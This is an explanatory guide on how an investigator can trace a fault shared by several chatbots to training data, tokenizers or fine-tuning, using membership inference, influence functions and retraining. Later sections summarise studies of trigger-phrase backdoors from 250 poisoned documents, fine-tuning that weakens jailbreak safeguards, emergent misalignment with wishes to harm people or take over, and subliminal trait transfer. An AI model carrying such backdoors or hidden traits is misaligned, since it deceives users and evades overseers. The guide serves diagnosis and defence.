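The shops' investigator has traced the invented deadlines to base A or its tokenizer. If the tokenizer is not the cause, A may have learned the fault from its pretraining data. Suppose the failing chatbots usually give a deadline of 37 days, and a consumer-advice page copied on several websites wrongly states that the legal limit for returns is 37 days.

To blame that page, the investigator has to show that A's developer trained on it and that it caused the failure. The page could have appeared once among billions of others and had no effect on A, or A could have learned the same mistake from another source.

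If the page is the cause, unrelated base models trained on it should give the same wrong answer, and comparable models trained without it should not.

| Models trained on the page | Comparable models trained without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Rarely fail | The page, or something that usually accompanies it in datasets |
| Fail | Fail | Another source, or no shared source |
| Some fail | Rarely fail | The page matters only under certain conditions, such as enough copies |
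| Rarely fail | Fail | Something other than the page |

A few developers publish their training data, so the investigator can search it for the page. For most models, the investigator has to infer whether the page was included without seeing the data.

### Testing for a single text

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text, which is low when the model gives each token a high probability. A model should predict a text better after training on it, but it also predicts text made of ordinary phrases well, even if it never saw that exact text.

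*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily tests for whether a model was trained on a text can mislead. One well-known test, Min-K% Prob, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. It had an AUC of about 0.7 on a benchmark that compared Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which could have been in the models' training data, with newer ones, which could not. But when the researchers compared Wikipedia articles from the training data with similar ones that the developer had held back, the AUC was close to 0.5, no better than guessing. They then replaced the benchmark's older articles with held-back ones, so that none of the articles had been used in training. The AUC was still 0.7, so the test was detecting the age of the articles.

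Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured how many copies a model must see before its loss gives them away. The study used infini-gram, a public index that counts exact occurrences of a sentence in published training data. It compared sentences from novels with versions that mostly differed by one word and did not occur in the data. These are the results for OLMo-2 1B:

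| Sentences | Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| From the middle of novels | 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| From the middle of novels | 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| From the middle of novels | 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | Median of 1,192 | 0.83 |

The differences between the first three rows are within the margin of error. The last row uses only 12 famous lines, and sentences with that many copies in one collection tend to be common in others too, so the test cannot separate exposure from fame. When Nik Khah used the same model but compared the same 12 lines with newly written prose instead of edited versions, the AUC rose to 0.94.

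An investigator therefore can't expect to detect a few dozen copies of the 37-day page this way.

### Testing for a whole dataset

Weak evidence from single texts can add up over many texts. If the consumer-advice site has thousands of pages, the investigator can test them together, which Maini and colleagues call dataset inference:

1. Collect pages from the site, along with similar texts that the developer cannot have had, such as unpublished drafts.
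2. Divide each group into two parts.
3. Run 52 membership tests on the first parts, and fit a linear model that learns which tests best distinguish the two groups.
4. Score the second parts with that model, and use a t-test to check whether the published pages look significantly more like training data than the drafts do.

They repeated this with ten random divisions and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). This rule is strict because even ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just below their threshold of 0.1.

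With 1,000 texts per group, the method identified the training data in all 20 parts of the Pile, often with p-values around 10⁻³⁰. It produced no false positives in 20 trials where both groups were held-out texts, but that result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14%. Those trials also used only 500 texts per group, which made them less likely to detect small differences.

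The main difficulty is finding a fair comparison group. An editor's corrections could make a published page easier to predict than its draft, even for a model that has seen neither. The drafts must also have stayed private.

The method needs the model's loss, which many services don't provide. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) avoids this requirement by fine-tuning the model on part of the suspect dataset and observing its replies on the rest. It reports that the replies change more if the model was originally trained on the dataset. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also needs only text replies, but its method does not work when the developer used less than half of the dataset. This limits its use here because developers often filter the datasets they download.

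### When the model saw a near copy

News agencies sell the same article to many papers, and websites copy each other with small changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested how this duplication affects membership inference. They fine-tuned copies of Pythia-2.8B on news articles, randomly choosing the articles for each copy.

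A standard test gave false alarms on 99.70% of articles that the model had not seen but that had a near copy in its training data. The test had been set to give false alarms on 1% of articles when the model had seen neither the article nor anything close to it.

The overall false-alarm rate depends on how common near copies are. If 10% of the absent articles have one, the rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. Removing duplicates does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed articles that were at least 80% alike and retrained the models. When they set the test to a 5% false-alarm rate, it still falsely flagged 92% to 99% of articles with less similar copies. Paraphrases with different wording caused false alarms only 10% of the time.

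This matters a great deal in a copyright case, where the exact text is at issue, but less when tracing a fault, because a copy of the page with the same mistake can teach a model the same thing. However, if one website corrected 37 days to 30 and changed nothing else, the test could not show which version the model saw. A careful report would say only that the developer trained on the page or a near copy, which the test detects well (AUC 0.98).

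### Reading a dataset from the tokenizer's vocabulary

Many companies publish their tokenizers even when they keep their data and weights secret. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use these vocabularies for membership inference. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, October 2026) presents an improved method.

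Both rely on rare tokens. Suppose a string must occur 1,000 times to become a token, and it occurs 400 times on the suspect website and 700 times in the rest of the data. The token will exist only if the website was in the data. A token for a common word can't show whether a particular website was included, because the word would have become a token without it.

The investigator doesn't know the real counts, so Jain and colleagues train 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers on random samples of similar websites. They treat a token as rare if it appears in few of these tokenizers. They then measure how much of the suspect website's text the target tokenizer turns into rare tokens, and compare the result with those from the comparison tokenizers that were not trained on the website.

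Both studies tested 4,133 websites, half of which were in the target tokenizer's training data:

| Vocabulary | Method | AUC | Websites found with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 tokens | Tong and colleagues | 0.693 | 26.8% |
| 80,000 tokens | Jain and colleagues | 0.750 | 23.5% |
| 200,000 tokens | Tong and colleagues | 0.771 | 34.6% |
| 200,000 tokens | Jain and colleagues | 0.875 | 36.8% |

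Even in the best case, the test misses nearly two-thirds of the websites at that false-positive rate, so a negative result means little. Larger websites are easier to detect. With 200,000 tokens, the AUC for Tong and colleagues' method rose from 0.747 for websites with fewer than 400 samples to 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200. Both studies used one web collection and assumed that the investigator could gather similar text, which may be harder to do when a company's data mixture is private.

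A positive result also concerns the tokenizer's training data. Tong and colleagues report that Meta, Google and DeepSeek built their tokenizers from their models' own pretraining data, but the two datasets differed for OLMo and perhaps in the case of OpenAI's polluted tokens.

### Searching open training data

If the training data is public, the investigator can search it directly. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 to do this for its OLMo models. The tool finds passages in a model's reply that also occur word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest and most unusual ones. It then shows the training documents that contain them, usually within seconds, although the data runs to trillions of tokens.

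The institute warns users not to treat these documents as the cause of the reply. A search for "37 days" would also find pages about visas and sports injuries. Even the consumer-advice page could be irrelevant if the model learned the mistake from a forum post that said "just over five weeks", which an exact search would miss.

A model can also complete a passage exactly without having trained on a match for it. For this reason, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) criticizes definitions of training-data membership based on overlapping strings of words. A text match in the training data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to show where a reply came from.

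Nik Khah points out that an exact-match search misses copies with a different quotation mark or line break, so its count is a minimum. A broken index can also return zero matches, so the study began every batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the data.

### Estimating the influence of each example

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if its developer left out one training example and trained it again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, written here slightly more simply:

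I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, such as the consumer-advice page, and z′ is the customer's question with the wrong answer. L is the loss, and its gradient, ∇L, lists how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change.

Training on a page changes the weights to make that page more likely. If the same change also makes the wrong answer more likely, the page gets a positive score. The Hessian adjusts the score for the rest of the training data, which constrains some weights more than others.

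For example, a model might have only two weights and a gradient of (2, 1) for the wrong answer. Page P has the gradient (2, 0) and page Q has (0, 3). Without the Hessian, P scores 2 × 2 = 4 and Q scores 1 × 3 = 3. With the Hessian, if the other data constrains the first weight four times as strongly as the second, P's score falls to 1 and Q becomes more influential.

The formula assumes that training has settled at a point where any small change to the weights would increase the loss, which is usually untrue of large models. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a model with billions of weights. Practical methods use approximations such as K-FAC, EK-FAC, TrackStar and TRAK.

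### How often attribution finds the responsible examples

To check these methods, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on a full dataset and one on the same dataset with particular facts or grammatical patterns removed. They looked at answers that only the first model got right. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced names in supporting documents, for example Microsoft with Google, so that a keyword search could not easily find them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts that the model could not have learned anywhere else.

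| Benchmark | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sindlinger and colleagues, grammar | Share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contain the pattern | 30% to 86%, depending on the pattern |
| Sindlinger and colleagues, facts | Share of the ten top-ranked sentences that support the fact | At most 26% or 35%, depending on the dataset |
| Jiao and colleagues, facts | Share of supporting documents among the 50 top-ranked | 50% to 63% for the best attribution method on each model |
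| Yu and colleagues, one document per fact | Share of responsible documents found | TRAK about 90%, EK-FAC 70% |
| Yu and colleagues, 50 documents per fact | Share of responsible documents found | TRAK below 10%, EK-FAC 45% |

The last row is a problem for tracing shared faults, because a mistake that reaches several models has probably been repeated many times. Adding documents that merely resembled the question also hurt performance, reducing TRAK's results to nearly zero.

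Yu and colleagues found a partial explanation. The usual gradient for each token includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the token. Once a model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the token that states the fact keeps only 1% of its weight, and averaging over the document dilutes it further with uninformative words. Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

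The wrong documents these methods pick are often related to the right ones. When Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the source of facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. In a test by Jiao and colleagues with harmful training examples, the methods often picked refusals of harmful requests, which use similar language but teach the opposite behaviour.

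A keyword search is a sensible first step because it takes very little time or computing power. It did well on the invented facts, which had distinctive names, but found only 24% to 31% of the supporting documents in DATE-LM. The investigator can then use influence scores to find other documents that may be responsible, and should read them before blaming anyone.

### Retraining without the suspected data

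The most direct test of cause is to remove the suspected documents, retrain the model and check whether the failure disappears. A second model should be trained with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed instead, because any change to the data can alter some answers.

The retraining by Sindlinger and colleagues shows why this control matters. They removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and some that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but the new model got 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the original had answered correctly wrong, and got about 160 others right that the original had missed. They suggest that removing mentions of Warsaw, for example, made the model less likely to give it as a wrong answer for the Czech capital. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of these changes may be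 due to chance.

The retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours. An option that takes less compute is to add the suspected documents to a clean model's training and see whether the failure appears. If it does, the documents can cause the failure, but another source may have caused it in the original model.

### 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a fault themselves, so they knew its cause. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They trained 72 models in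 total, using three random seeds for each combination and adding some runs with different amounts of clean data.

The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

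An investigator therefore can't dismiss a set of documents just because it is a tiny part of the data. Checking a random sample may miss it. If the documents in the largest dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and a random sample of a million would have a 38% chance of including none of the 250 poisoned ones. Someone who knew the trigger phrase could find them all with one search.

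These results also show a weakness in retraining tests. Suppose a dataset contains 500 poisoned documents and the investigator finds and removes half of them. The remaining 250 are still enough to cause the fault, so the retrained model fails as before and the removed documents appear harmless. Influence functions have the same problem because they estimate the effect of removing one example at a time, which is small when hundreds of documents teach the model the same thing.

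The number 250 is not a general threshold. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. A factual error also has to compete with pages that state the correct fact, whereas the rest of these models' training data had no examples of what should follow the trigger. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

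### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique, but "vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (The Conversation, 2025), Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. Scanning software had read straight across the columns, joining "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the next. The phrase later appeared in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a translation error, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

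The researchers gave language models excerpts from the old papers and checked how the models continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the false term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which come from different companies, also made the mistake. The researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that formed part of GPT-3's training data.

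This is close to the expected pattern for a data fault. Such an odd phrase is unlikely to arise independently in models from two companies, and the older models had different training data. But GPT-3 is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, so it may have memorized more, and nobody retrained it without the phrase to test this. The pattern also doesn't show whether the models learned the phrase from the badly scanned papers, the later ones or both, which matters to anyone who wants to clean the data.

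### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion image links and captions that the German non-profit LAION published for training image models. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. Specialist services compared digital fingerprints of the files with those of known illegal images, so Thiel did not need to view the images himself.

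LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and child-protection organizations in Britain and Canada. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new version and delete whatever LAION had removed.

Some image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, were fairly easy to link to LAION-5B because their developers had said that they trained on parts of it. It is harder to establish whether the illegal images in the dataset enabled those models to produce similar material. Thiel thought that the images probably had some influence, but noted that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about adult sexual content. Removing the illegal images might therefore leave much of that ability in place.

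There was a case for withdrawing the dataset whatever the answer, because the images were illegal to possess and circulating them harmed the victims.

### When developers do not disclose their data

For a closed model, the available tests depend on what the company offers:

| What the investigator can get | Possible test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The tokenizer | Vocabulary test | The model may have had different data |
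| Token probabilities | Dataset inference | Needs similar texts that have stayed private |
| Fine-tuning through the company's service | Compare replies before and after tuning on part of the dataset | Tests a whole dataset, not a single page |
| Text replies only | Look for a distinctive error in several companies' models | The models may share some other source |

None of these tests shows cause. The investigator can get stronger evidence by adding the suspected pages to an open model's training data and checking whether the model starts to produce the 37-day promise. If it does, and the closed models show signs of having trained on the same website, the pages are a plausible but unproven cause.

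The developer can find out much more with little effort. Nik Khah reports that counting a sentence in a fully indexed collection takes about 30 milliseconds. The investigator could therefore send base A's developer a list of sentences from the consumer-advice page and ask how often each occurs in the training data. The developer could answer without showing anyone the data, but outsiders would have to trust the count.

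## Testing for a fine-tuning fault

If the invented deadlines come from base A, the fault could have entered through A's pretraining data or, if A was already chat-tuned, through its developer's fine-tuning. A shop or its contractor can also introduce a fault when fine-tuning a model.

If fine-tuning caused a fault, the model should not have it before tuning. Other models tuned the same way should acquire it, even if they started from different bases, and models tuned differently should not. Real cases often don't fit this pattern neatly, because the same tuning data can harm one base and leave another almost unchanged.

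### Finding the step that introduced the fault

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Suppose A's developer gives the investigator these four:

| Checkpoint of A | Invents deadlines |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 5% |
| After training on example conversations | 6% |
| After training on ratings of answers | 57% |
| Released version | 58% |

The fault apparently entered when the developer trained A on ratings. But a raw pretrained model continues text instead of answering questions, so its 5% could just mean that it rarely tried to answer. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, avoided this problem by having raw and chat-tuned models finish sentences. The investigator could give each checkpoint the shop's policy, followed by "Customers can return this item", and have it finish the sentence.

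Checkpoints saved during a single training stage can show when a fault appears. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models to write insecure code, which made some of them behave badly on unrelated questions. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no measurable harm elsewhere. The bad behaviour appeared later, so the length of training mattered as well as the data.

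Results from a single checkpoint can be misleading. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) attacked a model at ten points while fine-tuning it on legal questions. The attack's success rate varied between 57.5% and 71.25% with no clear trend.

If a developer used LoRA, the investigator may not need checkpoints. The weights that LoRA adds form an adapter, which developers often distribute as a separate file. If the failure disappears when the investigator runs the model without the adapter, the adapter contributes to the failure. If the developer has merged the adapter into the model's weights, subtracting the base model's weights recovers the adapter's changes, though quantization makes this inexact. Removing an adapter also removes everything else the model learned from fine-tuning, so the investigator should check that the model still tries to answer.

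Next, the investigator should go back to the last checkpoint without the fault and repeat the tuning with one ingredient changed, such as the data, the reward model or the learning rate. They should also run the original recipe unchanged, to confirm that the fault returns, and run it with similar but harmless data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuned models, pairs each harmful tuning set with a harmless one and measures changes from the base model. These comparisons help avoid blaming the data for faults that the base model already had or that almost any tuning would cause. Finally, the investigator can apply the suspected recipe to an unrelated base model.

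### How tuning data weakens safeguards

Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets, stopping each run at the same training loss. They then tried three automated jailbreak methods on every copy.

| Tuning data | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| General instructions | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
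| Harmful requests with harmful answers (two datasets) | 42.5% and 61.7% |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that ordinary specialist data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but their evidence is thin. They tried 80 harmful requests with each of three attack methods, and successes rose from 45 of 240 before tuning to between 48 and 52 after. With only one training run per dataset, the increase could easily be chance. They also sent 400 harmful requests without any attack. The model complied with 17% before tuning and 17% to 17.75% after tuning on the four ordinary datasets.

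The harmful datasets clearly weakened the safeguards, and they did so on other base models too, as expected of a fine-tuning fault. They raised one attack's success rate from 23.0% to 41.3% and 54.0% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 21.3% to 38.8% and 52.5% on Falcon 7B.

Ordinary data did more damage than it did here in the backdoor experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, where harmless coding data made even the untampered Llama model far easier to jailbreak. Their model, data and attack were all different, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. An investigator should measure how the suspected data affects the particular base model instead of relying on either result.

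### Inherited skills and learned shortcuts

A fine-tuned model may inherit a skill from its parent model but acquire a weakness in that skill during fine-tuning. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, looked for this in Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to tell malicious scripts from harmless ones in PowerShell, a Windows command language. Fetterman used 293 pairs of scripts. In each pair, a malicious script and a harmless one contained the same suspicious command, so the command alone did not show which script was malicious.

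Interfering with four components in one layer cut Foundation-Sec's average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the verdict in 87 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct relied on the same layer, but with a somewhat different mix of components. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited this mechanism and that tuning concentrated it.

Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that Foundation-Sec had recognized, without changing what they did. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts and Llama missed none. Sixteen of the misses came from four kinds of rewriting that worked every time, but Fetterman had tried each on only four scripts. In the missed scripts examined most closely, the inherited components still reacted as they do to malicious code, but other parts of the network reversed their effect. The two models share a tokenizer, so the way they split text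 can't explain the difference in their results.

Two things weaken the case against the tuning:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a sibling of Foundation-Sec, not its parent. Foundation-Sec's developers started from the raw Llama model, trained it further on security text and then tuned it to follow instructions. Either step could have created the weakness, or Meta's own chat tuning could have made Llama more robust.
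- Llama leans more towards "malicious" in general. Its average margin was 8.15, against 3.75 for Foundation-Sec, and it wrongly flagged more harmless scripts. A model like that will miss fewer malicious scripts however they are written. Adding rewritten harmless scripts to the test would show how much this matters.

Fetterman also offers a quick check that needs no rewritten scripts. It blanks out a command in an ordinary malicious script and measures how the model's confidence changes. For one download command, confidence fell in Llama and rose in Foundation-Sec, a sign that training had changed the command's role. Rewriting that command later fooled Foundation-Sec. The check missed another command that also proved vulnerable, so a clean result is only weak evidence that rewriting a command won't fool the model.

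### Splitting a response into pretraining and fine-tuning

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a particular prompt. The method needs the weights of both the fine-tuned and pretrained models.

Each layer of a language model adds a list of numbers to a running total, and the final total determines the next token. TuCo works through the layers as follows:

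1. Give the fine-tuned model's current total to the fine-tuned layer and to the matching pretrained layer.
2. Count the pretrained layer's output as the pretraining part, and the difference between the two outputs as the fine-tuning part.
3. Add the fine-tuned layer's output to the total and move on to the next layer.
4. Add up each part over all the layers, using the numbers for the last token of the prompt.

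The score is F / (P + F), where P is the size of the summed pretraining part and F is the size of the summed fine-tuning part. For example, a model with two layers and two numbers per token might have pretrained layers that output (3, 1) and (1, 2), and fine-tuned layers that output (3, 2) and (2, 2). The pretraining parts add up to (4, 3), which has a size of 7. The fine-tuning parts are the differences, (0, 1) and (1, 0), which add up to (1, 1), with a size of 2. The score is 2/9, or about 0.22.

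Nuti and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. The score was usually higher for chat messages than for ordinary web text, as it should be. It was lower when a jailbreak succeeded, which suggests that some jailbreaks work by weakening the influence of fine-tuning. The score distinguished successful jailbreak prompts from unsuccessful ones with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.94 on four of six models. On the other two, the AUC was 0.66 and 0.51, though one of those models, Llama 3 8B, had hardly any successful jailbreaks to detect.

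A high score on the return-deadline questions would not prove that fine-tuning caused the wrong answers, because fine-tuning may also contribute a great deal to correct ones. A better test uses the same decomposition but multiplies the fine-tuning part by a number such as 0.75 or 1.25 at every layer. Nuti and colleagues used this method to change how often models agreed with political and religious statements. If invented deadlines become rarer as the investigator reduces the fine-tuning part, and the answers otherwise stay sensible, fine-tuning probably promotes the invented deadlines. The test still would not show which dataset or setting was responsible.

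### Preference data and reward models

In A's case, the fault appeared when the developer trained on ratings. These ratings usually come as pairs of answers with one marked as better. A developer can train a reward model on the pairs and use its scores to fine-tune the model, or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs directly.

Begin and colleagues link this stage to correlated errors. DPO raised the error correlation between repeated runs of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model from 0.47 to 0.75, and also raised it in the smaller version described earlier. In their simulated prediction market, ten copies of a Llama model together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%).

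The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and were not real forecasts. Each had one right and one wrong option. Part of the rise may also come simply from the model's answers becoming less random, which makes repeated runs agree more. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 without further training.

An investigator could test whether shared preference data makes different companies' models fail alike by tuning two unrelated base models on the same data and checking whether the correlation between them rises. The four model families in the experiment had an average correlation of 0.40 with each other, but they had not been fine-tuned with a common recipe.

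A biased reward model is another possible cause, but the bias may have come from the reward model's own base. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models on different bases with identical data and settings, and found that they still differed in the values they favoured. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. It also found that reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on the Skywork dataset did. To separate the effects of base and data, the investigator can train a reward model on each combination of two bases and two preference datasets, then calculate the interaction as before.

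Preference data can also carry a bias that a reader would not notice. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, studied logit-linear selection, a method that builds a biased dataset from an existing one without writing any new text. It uses a model that has been told, for example, to love owls. For each pair of answers, it calculates:

[log p(better, told) − log p(worse, told)] − [log p(better) − log p(worse)]

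Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and "told" means the instruction about owls is present. If the better answer is three times as probable as the worse one when the instruction is present, and twice as probable when it is absent, the score is log 3 − log 2, or 0.41. Training another model on the highest-scoring pairs can give it the same preference.

Whether the bias transfers depends on the training settings. Feng and colleagues found no transfer when DPO only weakly constrained the model to stay close to its starting point, and more transfer when the constraint was strong. So if two developers use the same preference data, only one of their models may end up with the bias.

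### Emergent misalignment: one dataset, several families

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow tuning data can cause a broad fault. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, its replies to unrelated questions included wishes to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for producing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

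Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families. They tuned each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, three others in only one, and seven in neither. The effect was generally stronger in larger models.

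*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* nevertheless describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, and says even a very small adapter can cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is more cautious, citing Schreiber and Goldstein as well as another study of open models, by Dickson, that found rates well under 1%.

Different tuning data probably explains some of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite results by Chua and colleagues in which insecure code did not misalign Qwen3-32B, whereas medical data produced a misalignment rate of about 42%. The same medical data produced a rate of only 0% to 9% in the 8-billion-parameter version. The outcome evidently depends on the combination of data and base model, so failing to reproduce the fault on another base model does not rule out the data as the cause.

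The base model also affects which questions get misaligned answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Fine-tuning on unrelated datasets can produce much the same fault. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on prompts outside those subjects. Two products can therefore both give misaligned answers without having shared any tuning data.

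### Subliminal learning: the base matters more

In emergent misalignment, a reader can usually see that something is wrong with the tuning data. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data that looks meaningless, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. If the student started from the same base model as the teacher, it often picked up the preference.

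The proposed explanation is that the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, so learning to imitate the teacher, even on lists of numbers, moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. For a student with different starting weights, that direction has no particular connection with owls.

The training method makes a large difference. In Feng and colleagues' version, students learned from 25,800 number sequences written by a teacher model that favoured cats. Students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, but 87% of the time after training with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. With much more data, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference.

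Later studies disagree about whether a shared base is necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. The preference rate rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, and in several cases it fell. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model passed on the skill of counting letters through its answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base improved, but a student built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

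In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of small experiments and found transfer between separately trained models, but it was much weaker. They compared students of biased teachers with control students that had learned from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
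| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |

The models were small, and the traits were mostly preferences for animals. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language. A shared base therefore seems to make subliminal learning much stronger, but it doesn't seem to be essential.

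Sharing a base model matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token rather than from finished text. With this method, Tang, Anand and Paulo passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the student then trains directly on the teacher's unusually high probability for "bear", even if the word never appears in the text. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer in their tests.

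Ordinary prose also carries traits between model families more easily than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted preferences in filtered answers to everyday instructions, and the method worked whichever model wrote the answers or learned from them. Feng and colleagues cite later work that found people and language models could often spot subtle traces of the preference in those answers. These traces would explain why different base models learned the preference.

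### A common teacher that looks like a common base

Suppose two more shops' chatbots wrongly promise returns within 37 days. One uses base model D and the other uses an unrelated base model, E, but both shops fine-tuned their models on answers written by a third model, T. If T's answers contain the 37-day mistake, both chatbots can learn it.

The two chatbots may also share T's phrasing and other habits, so a test that compares only replies could match them to each other, or to T, more closely than to the control models. The jailbreak experiments showed that distillation can also make attacks transfer better between models with no weights in common. An investigator who can't see the weights could easily mistake either effect for a sign of a shared base.

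These tests help to tell the two explanations apart:

| Test | Result if the chatbots share a base | Result if they share only a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the chatbots' weights | Signs of copying | No signs of copying |
| Question the models as they were before fine-tuning | They already fail | They rarely fail |
| Repeat the fine-tuning without T's answers | The failure remains | The failure disappears |
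| Tune an unrelated base on T's answers | The failure rarely appears | The failure appears |

The first column assumes that the fault is in the base model. If two chatbots share both a base model and a teacher, copied weights alone don't show where the fault came from, so the re-tuning is the deciding test.

Finding the failure in T doesn't show that the students got it from T, because distillation may not pass the failure on. Distillation passed on almost none of R1's political refusals, for example. The investigator should search T's answers for deadlines. If there are none, T is an unlikely source of the failure in students built on other bases. If a student shares T's base, the answers could still carry the fault in a form that no reader would notice.

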